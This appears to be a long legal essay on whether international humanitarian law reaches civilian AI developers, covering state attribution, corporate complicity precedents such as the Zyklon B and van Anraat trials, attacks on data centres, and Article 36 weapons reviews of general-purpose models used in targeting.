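The treaties on mines and cluster munitions ban both use and development, so they do not fit a strict division between IHL and disarmament. The ICRC's *International Humanitarian Law and the Challenges of Contemporary Armed Conflicts* (2024) discusses them alongside the rules on sieges and hospitals, and also has a chapter on the nuclear ban treaty. A critic could reasonably say that modern IHL already covers development and that the division is out of date.

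The critic has a point about the label, but it does not bring AI development under the law, because the bans on development come from clauses about specific weapons. The negotiators would not have needed those clauses if the general rules already prohibited states from developing inhumane weapons.

The customary rules on weapons listed in the ICRC's guide to weapons reviews all concern use. They ban or limit the use of poison, expanding bullets, booby-traps, blinding lasers and several other weapons. The rules on landmines require armed forces to take particular care when using them, and require the mines to be removed or neutralised after the fighting, but do not ban them completely.

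A treaty's ban on development also binds only the states that accept it. The United States, Russia and China never joined the treaties on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions. In 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland gave notice that they were leaving the mine treaty. Once a state has left, the treaty no longer bars it from making anti-personnel mines, but the general rules of IHL still limit how it may use them.

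States could follow the example of the mine treaty and ban the development of some kind of AI for humanitarian reasons, but they would first have to define it. An anti-personnel mine is fairly easy to define, because it explodes when a person steps on it or comes close. General-purpose models have no comparable feature that would let a treaty ban the dangerous ones without also banning those people use for ordinary work.

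## Whom the law binds and when a civilian developer can be liable

The third claim, that IHL does not bind civilian developers as such, needs more qualification than the other two. A company can act on a state's behalf, and courts have punished businesspeople, two of them with death, for what they sold to a government at war.

### Who owes duties under the law

States owe most of the duties. They join the treaties and answer for what their soldiers and officials do. Organised armed groups also have duties, although they cannot join the Geneva Conventions. Common Article 3 binds "each Party to the conflict", which includes the rebels in a civil war. A common explanation for these groups' duties is that a state can bind everyone on its territory when it ratifies a treaty. On that theory, the drafters could also have written duties for companies into the Conventions, but they did not.

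IHL reaches individuals mainly through the law of war crimes, and civilians can commit these crimes. In the 2001 appeal of Jean-Paul Akayesu, a former mayor, the judges of the UN tribunal for Rwanda rejected the idea that only people with a special tie to a warring party could be guilty of war crimes.

Sari and Evans (2026), in *The military use of AI and the law of armed conflict*, point out that private businesses are not parties to the Geneva Conventions, so neither common Article 1 nor its counterpart in customary law binds them. They describe industry's obligations as "more limited and mostly indirect", arising from national criminal law, contracts and export controls.

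The ICRC's *Business and international humanitarian law*, a brochure for managers, disagrees. It says IHL binds anyone whose activities are closely linked to an armed conflict, including companies. This position has some merit, because it would be strange if each employee who helps to run a cyberattack had to obey IHL but the employer who organised the work had no duties. But the treaties never mention companies, and no international court has convicted one of a war crime. An employee's guilt also does not pass automatically to the employer, because countries differ on whether a company can commit a crime.

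This disagreement matters little for frontier AI until a company starts working for an army that is fighting. Even on the ICRC's broader view, a company has duties only where its work is closely linked to a conflict, and training a commercial model is not closely linked to one.

Several non-binding documents go further than the treaties. The UN's guiding principles on business and human rights (2011) and the OECD's guidelines for multinational enterprises (2023) both say that companies should respect IHL in armed conflict. Sari and Evans note that the OECD's wording leaves out the design and development of AI in peacetime. The Montreux Document is a statement by almost 60 states about private military and security companies. Sari and Evans think that, read broadly, it might cover a company whose language model powers a military application such as the Maven Smart System, the American targeting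 software. That reading would be strained, because the document is about armed guards and weapons maintenance, and it would still not create new obligations.

### When a company's work counts as the state's own

A state can be responsible for what a company does. According to Yang (2025), in *Applying International Law to AI in the Military Domain*, anyone claiming this must show that the conduct breached an international obligation and that the law attributes it to the state. The usual reference for attribution is a set of articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001.

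Under one of these articles, a company's conduct counts as the state's if national law empowers the company to exercise governmental authority and it is acting in that capacity. The standard example is a private firm that runs a prison. Under another, conduct counts as the state's if the company acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control.

The ICJ has read "control" narrowly. In 1986 it found that the United States had financed, trained and equipped the contras, a rebel force in Nicaragua, but it declined to attribute their violations of IHL to the United States. Attribution would have required the United States to have effective control of the operations in which the violations took place. Buying a software licence involves less control than financing and arming a rebel force, so it would not meet this test either.

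Suppose the laboratory in the earlier example signs a contract with the defence ministry. What the contract asks for makes a great deal of difference:

- If the ministry buys access to the same model as everyone else, the laboratory is an ordinary supplier and its conduct remains its own.
- If the ministry tells the laboratory to retrain the model on military data for a particular task, that retraining is probably done on the state's instructions. The earlier commercial training is not, because nobody in government instructed it.
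- If the laboratory's staff run the tool during operations and an officer tells them which area to search for targets, their work is very likely attributable to the state.
- If national law hands the laboratory a public function, such as deciding which prisoners to detain, it exercises governmental authority even when no officer is supervising it.

Sari and Evans reach a similar result for a business that supplies an AI platform and cloud services to the British Ministry of Defence. When the business acts under the ministry's instructions, direction or control, the ministry must ensure that those acts comply with IHL. Attribution is decided act by act, so it does not make the whole company part of the state.

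Recent disputes suggest that many AI suppliers are far from being under state control. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* recounts that Microsoft cut off an Israeli military intelligence unit's access to its cloud in 2025. *Code of War* (Bechrakis, 2026) reports that the Pentagon designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after a dispute in 2026, and that a federal judge blocked the designation on 26 March. A supplier that can refuse its customer or take it to court is hard to describe as that customer's instrument. The state would still be responsible for any particular piece of work the supplier did on its instructions.

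Attributing a company's conduct to the state makes the state responsible, not the company, and only if the conduct breaches one of the state's obligations. Sari and Evans note that IHL does not stop Britain from developing an AI system that it could never lawfully deploy. A company therefore does not cause the ministry to break IHL merely by building such a system on its orders.

### Zyklon B

Criminal law can apply directly to the people in a company. The best-known precedent concerns Zyklon B, a hydrogen cyanide pesticide used to kill lice and other vermin in clothing, barracks and ships. The SS used it to murder prisoners at Auschwitz and other camps. The Hamburg firm of Tesch & Stabenow distributed it and taught customers how to handle it.

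In March 1946 a British military court in Hamburg tried the firm's owner, Bruno Tesch, his deputy, Karl Weinbacher, and his gassing technician, Joachim Drosihn. The charge was that they had supplied poison gas for the extermination of Allied nationals in concentration camps, "well knowing that the said gas was to be so used". The court's legal adviser told the judges that the prosecution had to prove that the SS had gassed Allied nationals with Zyklon B, that the firm had supplied the gas, and that the accused knew its purpose.

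There was little doubt about the first two, so the trial was mostly about what the defendants knew. A former bookkeeper testified to having read Tesch's notes of a trip on which army officers discussed killing Jews. According to the bookkeeper, Tesch had suggested using the gas in a closed space, as was done to kill vermin, and had offered to train SS men. Tesch denied knowing that anyone used the gas on people. The judges convicted him and Weinbacher, who ran the firm during Tesch's frequent absences, and the British executed both men that May.

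The court acquitted Drosihn, the technician. Its legal adviser had pointed out that there was no evidence Drosihn could influence or prevent the deliveries to Auschwitz, and that without such power, knowledge alone would not make him guilty. The distinction could matter in an AI company, where many engineers work on a model but few decide who may buy it.

A second trial shows even more clearly that making the product was not the crime. In 1948 an American tribunal at Nuremberg ruled on charges against directors of the chemical company IG Farben, some of whom sat on the supervisory board of Degesch, the company that controlled Zyklon B. The judges accepted that large amounts of the gas had gone to the SS, but acquitted the directors on this point because the prosecution had not proved that they knew about the murders. Crowded camps obviously needed insecticide, so the directors could not tell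 what the gas was for even from a large order.

### Chemicals for Iraq

In the 1980s, the Dutch trader Frans van Anraat sold Iraq more than a thousand tonnes of thiodiglycol, a chemical that is used in dyes and inks but can also be converted into mustard gas in one step. Iraq made mustard gas from it and used the gas against Iran and Iraqi Kurds. Van Anraat said he had believed the chemical was for the textile industry.

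The Hague District Court did not believe him. In 2005 it convicted him of complicity in war crimes and sentenced him to 15 years in prison. An appeal court raised the sentence to 17 years in 2007, and in 2009 the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the conviction but cut six months from it because the proceedings had lasted too long.

Dutch law made the prosecutors' task somewhat easier because it treats people as acting intentionally if they knowingly accept a considerable chance that something will happen. A supplier can therefore be liable without being certain of the outcome. But the courts acquitted van Anraat of complicity in genocide because the evidence did not show he knew that the Iraqi leadership intended to destroy the Kurds as a group. The goods he sold were the same either way, and his guilt depended on what he knew about the buyer's plans.

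A company that releases a general-purpose model is in a different position from Tesch or van Anraat. It knows that some of its millions of users will probably do terrible things, but it does not know of a particular army's crimes. That could change after a sale. If the laboratory learns that the ministry's forces are using its model to select civilians as targets, and its managers keep updating the model for them, the managers would from then on be knowingly helping. A company that sells access through an API has more chance to learn of such use than a chemicals trader, and more power to stop helping. A company that published its weights before the war and has had nothing to do with the army since would not become liable by learning of the crimes later, because knowledge gained after the help has ended does not make that help a crime.

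### The Rome Statute

The Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court (ICC), gives the court jurisdiction over natural persons (human beings, not companies). France proposed including companies during the negotiations. *Of Code and Consequence*, an article on AI and incitement to genocide, reports that the proposal was defeated and cites the Zyklon B trial as an example of prosecuting industrialists rather than their companies. The ICC could therefore try a chief executive but not the company.

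Article 25(3)(c) of the Rome Statute covers anyone who, "for the purpose of facilitating" a crime, aids, abets or otherwise assists it, "including providing the means for its commission". The ICTY's earlier test was whether the accused gave practical help that had a substantial effect on the crime, knowing that it would assist. Purpose sounds harder to prove than knowledge, because a supplier may know what the customer is doing and only want to be paid.

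Lawyers disagree about how demanding the "purpose" requirement is. Some think the supplier must want the crime to happen. Others would infer purpose from a decision to keep helping with full knowledge. Article 25(3)(d) may cover some suppliers who lack that purpose. It applies to people who intentionally contribute to a crime by a group acting with a common purpose, and it is enough that they know the group intends to commit the crime.

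The test can decide a case, as it did in 2009, when a US appeals court considered a civil claim that the Canadian oil company Talisman had helped the government of Sudan commit atrocities. The court required proof that Talisman had acted with the purpose of assisting the atrocities, found too little evidence of this and ruled for the company.

National courts can apply a looser test. British law makes it an offence for anyone to aid or abet a grave breach, whether in Britain or abroad. Sari and Evans warn that people at companies supplying AI to British forces could be criminally liable for helping to launch disproportionate attacks. They add that these offences concern the deployment of an AI system, not its design or development.

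Yang observes that an autonomous system can obscure the intent and knowledge of the people who use it, which makes both harder to prove, and that if no officer intended an unlawful attack, there may be no crime for the supplier to have assisted. In *Criminal Accountability for AI-Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) argue that courts should adapt the rules on commanders and accomplices to decision-support systems rather than adopt strict liability, which would punish people without proof of fault. Either approach would change the law, and both concern systems used in war.

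### Executives on trial in 2026

Two recent prosecutions test how far this law reaches into ordinary business, though neither involves AI.

On 13 April 2026 a Paris court convicted the cement company Lafarge of financing terrorism. JusticeInfo's *Tough verdict against cement group Lafarge* (2026) reports that the company had paid €5.6 million to three armed groups in Syria to keep its factory there running. The former chief executive, Bruno Lafont, was sentenced to six years in prison, and his lawyer said he would appeal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Le cimentier Lafarge reconnu coupable de financement du terrorisme en Syrie*.

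The conviction was for financing terrorism, which is a separate offence from war crimes, and French law allows courts to convict companies as well as people. French investigators are still examining whether Lafarge was complicit in crimes against humanity. A Paris appeal court dismissed that charge in 2019, as TRIAL International's *Lafarge SA, Bruno Lafont and others* records, but France's highest court overturned the dismissal in 2021. It held that knowingly paying millions to an organisation with a purely criminal purpose can be complicity, even if the payer only wants to stay in business. An AI company could not rely on its commercial motives under that ruling either. But a defence ministry is not a purely criminal organisation, so a prosecutor would need to show that the company knew about particular crimes.

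The Swedish case is closer to IHL. Prosecutors accuse Ian Lundin and Alexandre Schneiter, former heads of an oil company, of complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan between 1999 and 2003. They say the two men asked the government to secure the company's exploration area, knowing that government forces would do this by attacking civilians. Both men deny it, and the defence expects a complete acquittal (Johansson, *Advokaterna om uppskjuten dom*, 2026). The court has postponed its judgment from 3 December 2026 to 17 February 2027 (Stockholms tingsrätt, *Judgment in the case concerning complicity in grave war crimes in Sudan*, 2026). A conviction would show that executives can be accomplices without supplying a weapon or anything that goes into one, but it would still depend on what they knew about an army's conduct in an actual war.

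### Industry builds, and the state answers

Criminal law mostly deals with extreme cases. For ordinary military AI products, Sari and Evans think that in Britain often nobody makes sure, at least not in time, that they can be used lawfully.

They describe two ways the British armed forces acquire AI. Traditionally, the ministry decides what it needs and asks companies to build it. In the newer approach, companies develop products with private money and then look for a military buyer. The defence company Anduril advertises that it works this way: "we don't wait for our customers to tell us what they need". Most of the design work is then finished before any government lawyer sees the product. The companies have the expertise, but IHL does not oblige them to build lawful systems; it places the obligation on the state, which did not design them.

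A ministry that discovers late that a system has a legal problem must pay for a redesign, restrict how its forces use the system, or abandon it. Sari and Evans worry that the more the ministry has spent and the more urgently it needs the system, the more it will be tempted to bend the law.

Companies have some reason to avoid this, since a law-abiding customer will not buy a product it cannot lawfully use. But most British AI firms are small, and many have no in-house lawyers, let alone experts in the law of war. The government has not helped them much. Its main guidance on military AI devotes almost 50 paragraphs to ethics and three to law, and tells developers to get their own legal advice. Sari and Evans want the ministry to work out what IHL requires of particular kinds of system and to tell companies early. The ICRC's *Collaboration without over-reliance* (2026) warns of the opposite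 danger, that a state will trust its supplier to have dealt with the law.

Companies' own rules set some limits where the law sets none. Bechrakis describes how OpenAI revised its policy to permit some defence work while still prohibiting the use of its systems to develop weapons, and argues that a company can revise such commitments again.

The gap is wider for a general-purpose model. Sari and Evans mostly discuss products meant for armed forces, where the developer at least knows who the customer will be. A laboratory training a commercial model could not follow detailed advice on tasks such as verifying targets, because it does not yet know whether anyone will use the model for them.

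### Data centres and engineers as targets

A civilian company can also lose its protection from attack. On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel attacked Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged soon afterwards. People in the Emirates lost access to banking and food-delivery apps. UNIDIR's *Clouds of war* (2026) calls this the first documented deliberate military attack on commercial data centres.

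A data centre is a civilian object unless it meets the definition of a military objective in Additional Protocol I, a definition that is also customary law. The data centre must make an effective contribution to military action, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. Just Security applies this test to data centres. A contract between Amazon and an army is not enough, because the particular building must serve the army or be about to. Storing military intelligence or running a targeting model there would count, but having once trained a model there that an army now uses elsewhere would not.

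The public evidence does not show whether any army was using the three centres. In Euronews' *Data centres are the new target in modern warfare during Iran war* (2026), Boulanin says it is very likely that the infrastructure was purely civilian and the attack therefore unlawful. Just Security is more cautious about the facts but notes that an attacker in doubt must presume an object to be civilian. Iranian state media said the purpose was to "identify the role" of the centres in supporting the enemy. If so, the attacker struck without first making the required assessment.

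When one building serves both a bank and an air force, the whole building can become a military objective. The ICRC would count damage to the building's civilian servers when judging whether an attack is proportionate, but the United States and Israel would not. All three would count harm to people inside and to other civilian buildings nearby.

Iran widened its threats on 31 March, when its Revolutionary Guard named 18 companies, including Google, Meta, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palantir, as legitimate targets and told their employees to leave their workplaces, according to IntelliNews' *IRGC threatens to strike US tech companies in retaliation for assassinations*. The Guard accused American technology and AI companies of helping to select people for assassination. IHL does not permit an attack on every office of a company because some of its products help an enemy, so the attacker has to examine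 each building separately. Amazon was not on the list, but its facilities in Bahrain suffered further damage in March and April, according to SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut. By October, Milanovic and Schmitt (2026) were also analysing Russian and Ukrainian attacks on data centres, in *Data Centers as Military Objectives*.

Civilians lose their protection from attack only if they take a direct part in hostilities, and only for as long as they do so. The ICRC's 2009 guidance sets three conditions for direct participation. The act must be likely to harm a party's military operations or protected people or objects. It must cause that harm directly, normally in a single step or as an integral part of a specific operation. It must also be designed to support one side against the other.

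Designing and making weapons normally fails the second condition, even in wartime, because too many steps separate the work from harm on the battlefield. Some experts the ICRC consulted doubted whether this would hold for a civilian whose expertise might decide a war, such as a nuclear scientist in the Second World War. That exception is controversial, and it would be alarming if armies applied it to leading AI researchers.

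The risk is greater for engineers who support a system while an army is using it. SIPRI's *The military AI industry’s involvement in armed conflict* (2026) predicts that many AI products will need constant monitoring and updates from their suppliers during use. An engineer who fixes a general fault in the software is probably still a civilian doing maintenance. An engineer who adjusts the model to find targets for an attack planned for that night is probably taking part in the attack, in which case the enemy may lawfully shoot at them while they are doing it. A colleague who works on the company's public chatbot in the same building remains a civilian. If the building has become a military objective, the enemy may attack it, but must count that colleague's likely death when deciding whether the attack would be proportionate.

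## How weapons reviews work and whether a general-purpose model would trigger one

Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a weapons review that can begin years before any fighting, when a state first studies a weapon it might want. Because the duty covers research, Article 36 is probably the most promising existing rule for anyone who wants IHL to reach an AI laboratory.

### What Article 36 requires

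Article 36 is a single sentence with four elements:

- The duty belongs to each "High Contracting Party", meaning a state that has joined the Protocol.
- It arises in the "study, development, acquisition or adoption" of something.
- That something must be "a new weapon, means or method of warfare".
- The state must determine whether any international rule that binds it, including those in the Protocol, would forbid it to use the new weapon, means or method, either always or only in certain situations.

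Article 36 does not define its key terms, and Buchan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Article 36 Legal Review*, describes considerable disagreement about them among states and scholars. The most important questions for AI are what counts as a "means" of warfare and when "study" begins.

### Who carries out the review

Each state reviews its own weapons, usually through its defence ministry. The ICRC's *A Guide to the Legal Review of New Weapons* (2006) describes the procedures that six states had made available by then. Belgium, the Netherlands, Norway and Sweden used committees, while Australia and the United States each gave the job to a senior military lawyer who consulted other experts. Sweden's committee included people from outside the defence ministry, such as an international lawyer from the foreign ministry.

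The ICRC thinks every party to the Protocol needs a formal procedure and a standing body to run it, but Buchan thinks a temporary committee or a single official is enough. Even a commander in the field could carry out a review with a legal adviser's help, though probably not for a complicated AI system.

Reviewers do not have to be engineers, but they need to understand what they are reviewing. Buchan explains why this is hard with AI. Developers often cannot say why a neural network produces a particular output, so good test results may be partly luck. A system may also behave unpredictably in surroundings that its training data did not cover, and one that keeps learning can develop new behaviour after testing. An enemy could also alter a school bus's appearance so that the system classifies it as a military vehicle. If the technical experts cannot show that a system is explainable, predictable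 and secure, Buchan expects reviewers to reject it or impose strict conditions, such as direct human control at all times.

With a commercial model, many of those experts work for the supplier. A ministry that rents access through an API does not have the weights and may know little about the training data. The ICRC's guide tells states to obtain all relevant information from the supplier before they buy, but Article 36 does not oblige the supplier to provide it, and a supplier that finds the questions too intrusive can give up the sale.

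### Weapons, means and methods

A weapon is usually understood as an instrument for carrying out attacks, which IHL defines as acts of violence against the adversary. Model weights do not injure anyone by themselves, but states also review whole weapon systems, which can include software. The Netherlands and Switzerland, for example, would review a targeting sensor together with the missile system it belongs to. Buchan treats Israel's Iron Dome air defence as one weapon system because nothing interrupts the chain between identifying a rocket and firing at it. On that reasoning, a general-purpose model that steered an armed drone to its targets would be part of a weapon.

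"Means of warfare" is a wider category than weapons. A much-quoted definition comes from Justin McClelland, an officer who carried out reviews for the British armed forces. It covers equipment, such as a mine-clearing vehicle, that is not a weapon but has "a direct impact on the offensive capability" of the force that owns it. A method of warfare is a general way of using weapons or means, such as bombing from high altitude or attacking with swarms of drones.

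### The dispute over decision-support systems

A decision-support system is harder to classify because its list of suggested targets cannot hurt anyone unless an officer chooses to act on it.

Buchan applies McClelland's definition to three systems that Israel reportedly used in Gaza. Lavender marks people as suspected members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, Gospel identifies buildings and other structures as possible targets, and Where's Daddy? tracks people to their homes. Although people make the final decision to attack, Buchan regards all three systems as means of warfare because they help the army identify whom and what to attack, and cites a 2023 article by Damian Copeland, Rain Liivoja and Lauren Sanders in support. Software that maps terrain or helps a ship navigate would not qualify.

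Klonowska (2022) thinks the focus on weapons is out of date and would have states review "technologies of warfare" instead. Klonowska proposes four criteria for deciding whether a piece of non-weapon technology needs a review:

1. Could its intended use break international law?
2. Will it be an integral part of critical military decisions, such as the choice of targets?
3. Does it interpret or filter information, so that people act on its output, or merely display it like a video feed?
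4. Does the state intend to use it in the conduct of hostilities?

Klonowska's example is a face-recognition algorithm originally developed without a military purpose. An army later builds it into software that compares faces from a drone's camera with a database of suspects. If the algorithm tends to misidentify certain women, its recommendations could lead to unlawful attacks even though a person approves each one. According to Buchan, Klonowska concludes in a longer article, *Article 36* (2022), that such systems are at least methods of warfare.

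The ICRC similarly considers a decision-support system a means of warfare if it is integrated into a weapon platform, and a method of warfare if it influences how forces use their weapons, according to Blanchard and Bruun (2025) in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting*. They add that states and experts have yet to address the question systematically.

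The United States reviews only weapons and weapon systems, not means and methods of warfare more generally. A US Army regulation further limits "weapon systems" to components that directly injure people or damage property. Target-ranking software on an officer's laptop probably falls outside that definition.

The broader view is more convincing for targeting software. A mistake in the target list can kill the wrong person as surely as a fault in the missile's guidance, and nobody doubts that states must review the missile. In a related argument, an abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Regan on AI-Enabled Weapons and the Law of War* (2026) says the debate focuses too much on the final moments of targeting, even though people, machines and institutional rules produce the outcome together over many stages.

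Article 36 does not extend to the company's training run. Regan's approach would include it if taken far enough, since training also affects which targets appear on the list. But Article 36 covers means "of warfare", and a company that trains a model for the public is not equipping anyone for a war.

### One language model, three jobs

Suppose an army uses the same language model for logistics, intelligence summaries and target ranking.

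When used for logistics, the model orders spare parts and plans fuel deliveries. It adds to the army's offensive capability only indirectly, as lorries and the payroll department do, and it does not inform decisions about whom to attack. Neither Buchan's approach nor Klonowska's would normally require a review.

Intelligence summaries are harder to classify. A model that condenses a thousand intercepted messages into a page selects information as well as displaying it. If diplomats use the page to follow an election abroad, that use is unrelated to hostilities, but if officers choose targets from it, the model needs a review under Klonowska's criteria and probably Buchan's. Because the same page could go to both groups, the ministry would need to decide beforehand which uses to allow.

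When the model ranks targets, Buchan, Klonowska and the ICRC would all expect a review, but the United States probably would not conduct one under its definition of a weapon system.

The model's weights could be identical in all three cases. *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026) argues that policy debates should assess particular AI systems and their applications, because AI in general is an enabling technology like electricity. Article 36 reviews already focus on particular systems and their uses, so reviewers can say little about a model that nobody has yet chosen for a military use.

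### What counts as new, and whether retraining does

A weapon can be new to one state after others have used it for years. The ICRC's guide covers anything a state intends to acquire for the first time, even off the shelf. A ministry must therefore still review a targeting tool even if the public already uses the underlying model. The guide also covers weapons modified after an earlier review, and existing weapons whose legality may change because the state has joined a new treaty.

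States and scholars disagree about how large a modification must be to require a new review. Britain says that any change in a system's use or capability leads to a further review, while Buchan requires a material change. Under this test, software that defends an army's own network would need another review if programmers modified it to pursue attackers into their networks, but a drone would not need one merely because engineers made it lighter to save fuel. Australia plans to review autonomous weapons throughout their service life, and Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders also favour repeated reviews, but Buchan considers this unnecessary.

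Whether a retrained AI model needs a new review depends on what the retraining changes. If a defence ministry has approved a model for summarising reports and then retrains it to rank targets, the model needs a new review because its function has changed. A patch that corrects the date format does not require one.

The difficult case is an upgrade. Say the supplier replaces the model inside a targeting tool with its latest version. The tool does the same job and makes fewer errors overall, but they may be different errors. The old version might have confused tractors with armoured vehicles, so the reviewers told officers to take special care in farming areas. The new version might confuse ambulances with supply trucks. The old test results, and the conditions that reviewers based on them, would then no longer fit the tool. This ought to count as a material change. The ICRC's guide supports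 that conclusion, since it calls for a new review when new evidence emerges about a weapon's performance or effects.

Commercial developers often release several versions a year. A ministry could write a fixed version into its contract and fall behind newer releases, or it could repeat its tests for each upgrade.

Buchan's rejection of continuous review looks weakest for systems that keep learning while in service. Such a system might change materially without anyone deciding to modify it, and the ministry would find out only if somebody kept checking.

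### How far "study" reaches

The best textual argument for extending Article 36 to AI research rests on the article's word "study". A state must begin its review as soon as it starts studying a weapon, although Buchan accepts that an early review can be less thorough than later ones. The ICRC's guide also extends review to weapons that are still only concepts.

Buchan takes "study" in Article 36 to mean research by a state or on its behalf. This covers a company under a government contract and a university with government funding, as long as they are researching new weapons, means or methods of warfare. If a state is developing surveillance software for its police, the duty to review it begins when the state decides that it would also be useful in war.

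Buchan also considers companies that make weapons for sale on the open market, where the question is whether the company's home state studies the weapon, for instance because it must decide whether to license an export. On this reading, a state studies a weapon whenever it scrutinises the weapon to fulfil a national or international legal obligation. That could cover a lot of what governments do with frontier AI.

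**Government grants.** If a science agency pays a university to make language models better at reasoning, Article 36 does not apply, because the research is not about a weapon or anything else meant for warfare. It would apply from the start if the defence ministry paid the same researchers to find camouflaged tanks in drone footage. Defence agencies also fund basic research that might be useful one day. A state could keep a lawyer informed about such a project, but there is very little for the lawyer to assess until somebody has a military use in mind.

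Buchan's reading works well if a company wants to sell targeting software to a foreign army, because the export licensing official is examining a means of warfare. It works less well for a general-purpose model or the chips used to train one, because an official checking whether the customer is really a bank has no weapon to examine.

Buchan's reading also has a problem even for obvious weapons. If a licence application triggers the duty, a state could escape it by letting companies export weapons without a licence, which would be less responsible. Under the ICRC's guide, a state should review weapons it produces itself for export. Licensing another party's sale is a different activity, and it is doubtful that the drafters meant "study" to include it.

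Some governments test frontier models to see whether they could help a user write malware or make a pathogen. Armies also want hacking skills, but the testers are examining a commercial product, usually to learn what criminals might do with it or whether it will follow its instructions. Article 36 reviews instead determine whether the state itself could lawfully use something in war.

The position would change if the testers passed their results to a military cyber command considering using the model against enemy networks. The command would then be studying a possible means of warfare, much as in Buchan's example of police software. Its lawyers would have to review the planned use, but Article 36 would give them no power to stop the company from releasing the model to everyone else.

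### Which rules apply, and why normal use matters

Reviewers first check whether a treaty or customary rule specifically bans or restricts the weapon. If none does, they apply the general rules, such as the prohibitions on weapons that are indiscriminate or cause unnecessary suffering. The ICRC says they should also consider the Martens Clause, though Buchan sees the clause only as an aid to interpretation.

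The review extends beyond IHL, because Article 36 refers to any international rule that binds the state. If an army planned to use a model for mass surveillance, for example, Buchan would expect the reviewers to consider the right to privacy. But Article 36 does not require them to judge whether a system is efficient, ethical or worth the money, or to assess AI risk in general. The possibility of a model escaping its developer's control would matter only if it affected whether the state could use the model lawfully.

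Limiting reviews to a weapon's normal or expected use almost entirely rules out reviewing a model that nobody has adapted for military work. The ICRC's guide lists the facts reviewers should gather, including the intended types of target, how the weapon causes damage, the failure rate of its targeting mechanism and the size of the wounds it inflicts. A company training a commercial model could not supply any of these facts, because the model has no targets and inflicts no wounds.

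Reviewers need a specific task in a specific setting to judge whom a model might harm and how often it would be wrong. The defense ministry usually chooses the task and setting, often long after training has finished. A company that already sells models to the Pentagon should expect that its next model may be used there too, but a reviewer can conclude little from knowing only that some army will use the model for something.

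### What a review can decide

The ICRC says a state must stop developing or acquiring a weapon if reviewers find that the state could never use it lawfully. If the weapon is lawful in some circumstances, reviewers can approve it with conditions or ask for design changes. Commanders receive any conditions in the rules of engagement or operating procedures.

Buchan gives the example of an autonomous vehicle with a machine gun. In tests it distinguishes soldiers from civilians well at low speed, on stable ground and in good weather, but much less well at high speed, on rough ground and in bad weather. The reviewers could give commanders a checklist so that they use it only in suitable conditions. With Where's Daddy?, the concern is that striking people at home endangers their families and neighbours, so Buchan would have the review warn commanders about excessive civilian harm and require a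 careful assessment before each attack. Commanders should also consider waiting until fewer civilians are nearby.

For a model that ranks targets, reviewers might require an analyst to check each entry against a separate source and set a minimum time for the check. Blanchard and Bruun warn that officers who work quickly with such systems may come to passively approve whatever the software recommends. A review that tested only the software would miss this, so reviewers should also watch officers using it under realistic time pressure.

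These conditions bind the armed forces. They affect the supplier only through the contract, for instance if the ministry asks for a version that shows how uncertain each ranking is. Even after a complete rejection, the company would lose only one military use of its model in one country, and it could go on training larger models for its other customers.

### The four stages under Article 36

Applied to the model in the earlier example, the steps of the review give these results:

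| Stage | Is a state studying, developing, acquiring or adopting the model? | Is it a weapon, means or method of warfare? | Must the state review it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No, because the company trains it for the commercial market | No | No |
| Release | Only if a state considers buying or using it | Not without a planned use in hostilities | No |
| Adaptation | Yes, the ministry buys it and develops it further | Yes for ranking targets, on the ICRC's and Buchan's view; no for office work | Yes for ranking targets, before the ministry signs the contract and again during development |
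| Targeting | Yes, the forces have adopted it | Yes, on the same view | The first review should be complete; a material change requires another |

The answers assume that the state has joined the Protocol. They would change if the defence ministry had commissioned the model for targeting, because Article 36 would then also cover the training.

The table also does not show a gap between release and adaptation. A ministry might buy a chatbot as office software for its whole staff without reviewing it, because nobody plans to use it in hostilities. Months later, an officer might ask it which of two bridges to bomb. The ministry has not bought or modified anything since, so its procurement officials have no occasion to send the chatbot for review. The same could happen with the Dutch military personnel who started using public chatbots on their own initiative, without a purchase.

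Article 36 might still apply if commanders knew that a general-purpose model was being used in targeting and let this become routine, because that would look like adopting a new method of warfare. It would be simpler for the ministry to prohibit any such use until its lawyers have reviewed it.

### Commercial models in military use

Armed forces have moved quickly from buying commercial models to using them in operations. SIPRI cites reports that AI from industry supported attacks in Gaza, Iran, Ukraine and Venezuela, though it notes that few cases have been publicly reported so far. For Venezuela, it links to a February 2026 *Guardian* article about Anthropic's model Claude and an American raid. Some armies also build their own models. Blanchard and Bruun cite a 2025 *Guardian* investigation into a ChatGPT-like tool that the Israeli military was building from a vast collection of Palestinian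 surveillance data.

Outsiders cannot easily tell whether lawyers reviewed any of these systems under Article 36 or an equivalent policy. The article does not bind the United States or Israel, and governments seldom announce reviews, so the lack of an announcement does not prove that there was no review. Military lawyers may also have advised on individual attacks, which is a separate duty.

The argument over military use of commercial models has been much more public where it concerns suppliers' terms. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), Anthropic had loosened its terms for national security customers but still prohibited "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 the US defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, ordered the Pentagon to include "any lawful use" language in its AI contracts. Anthropic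 refused such a term in February and was designated a supply chain risk in March.

Hegseth used two different laws to designate Anthropic a supply chain risk, and courts have ruled differently on the two designations. In August a judge in California struck down one as "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). In September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other, two to one. The majority thought the Pentagon could reasonably worry that an overly constrained model might shut down during an operation (Defense News 2026, *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic*). In October Anthropic, which says AI is not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Constantin 2026, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*).

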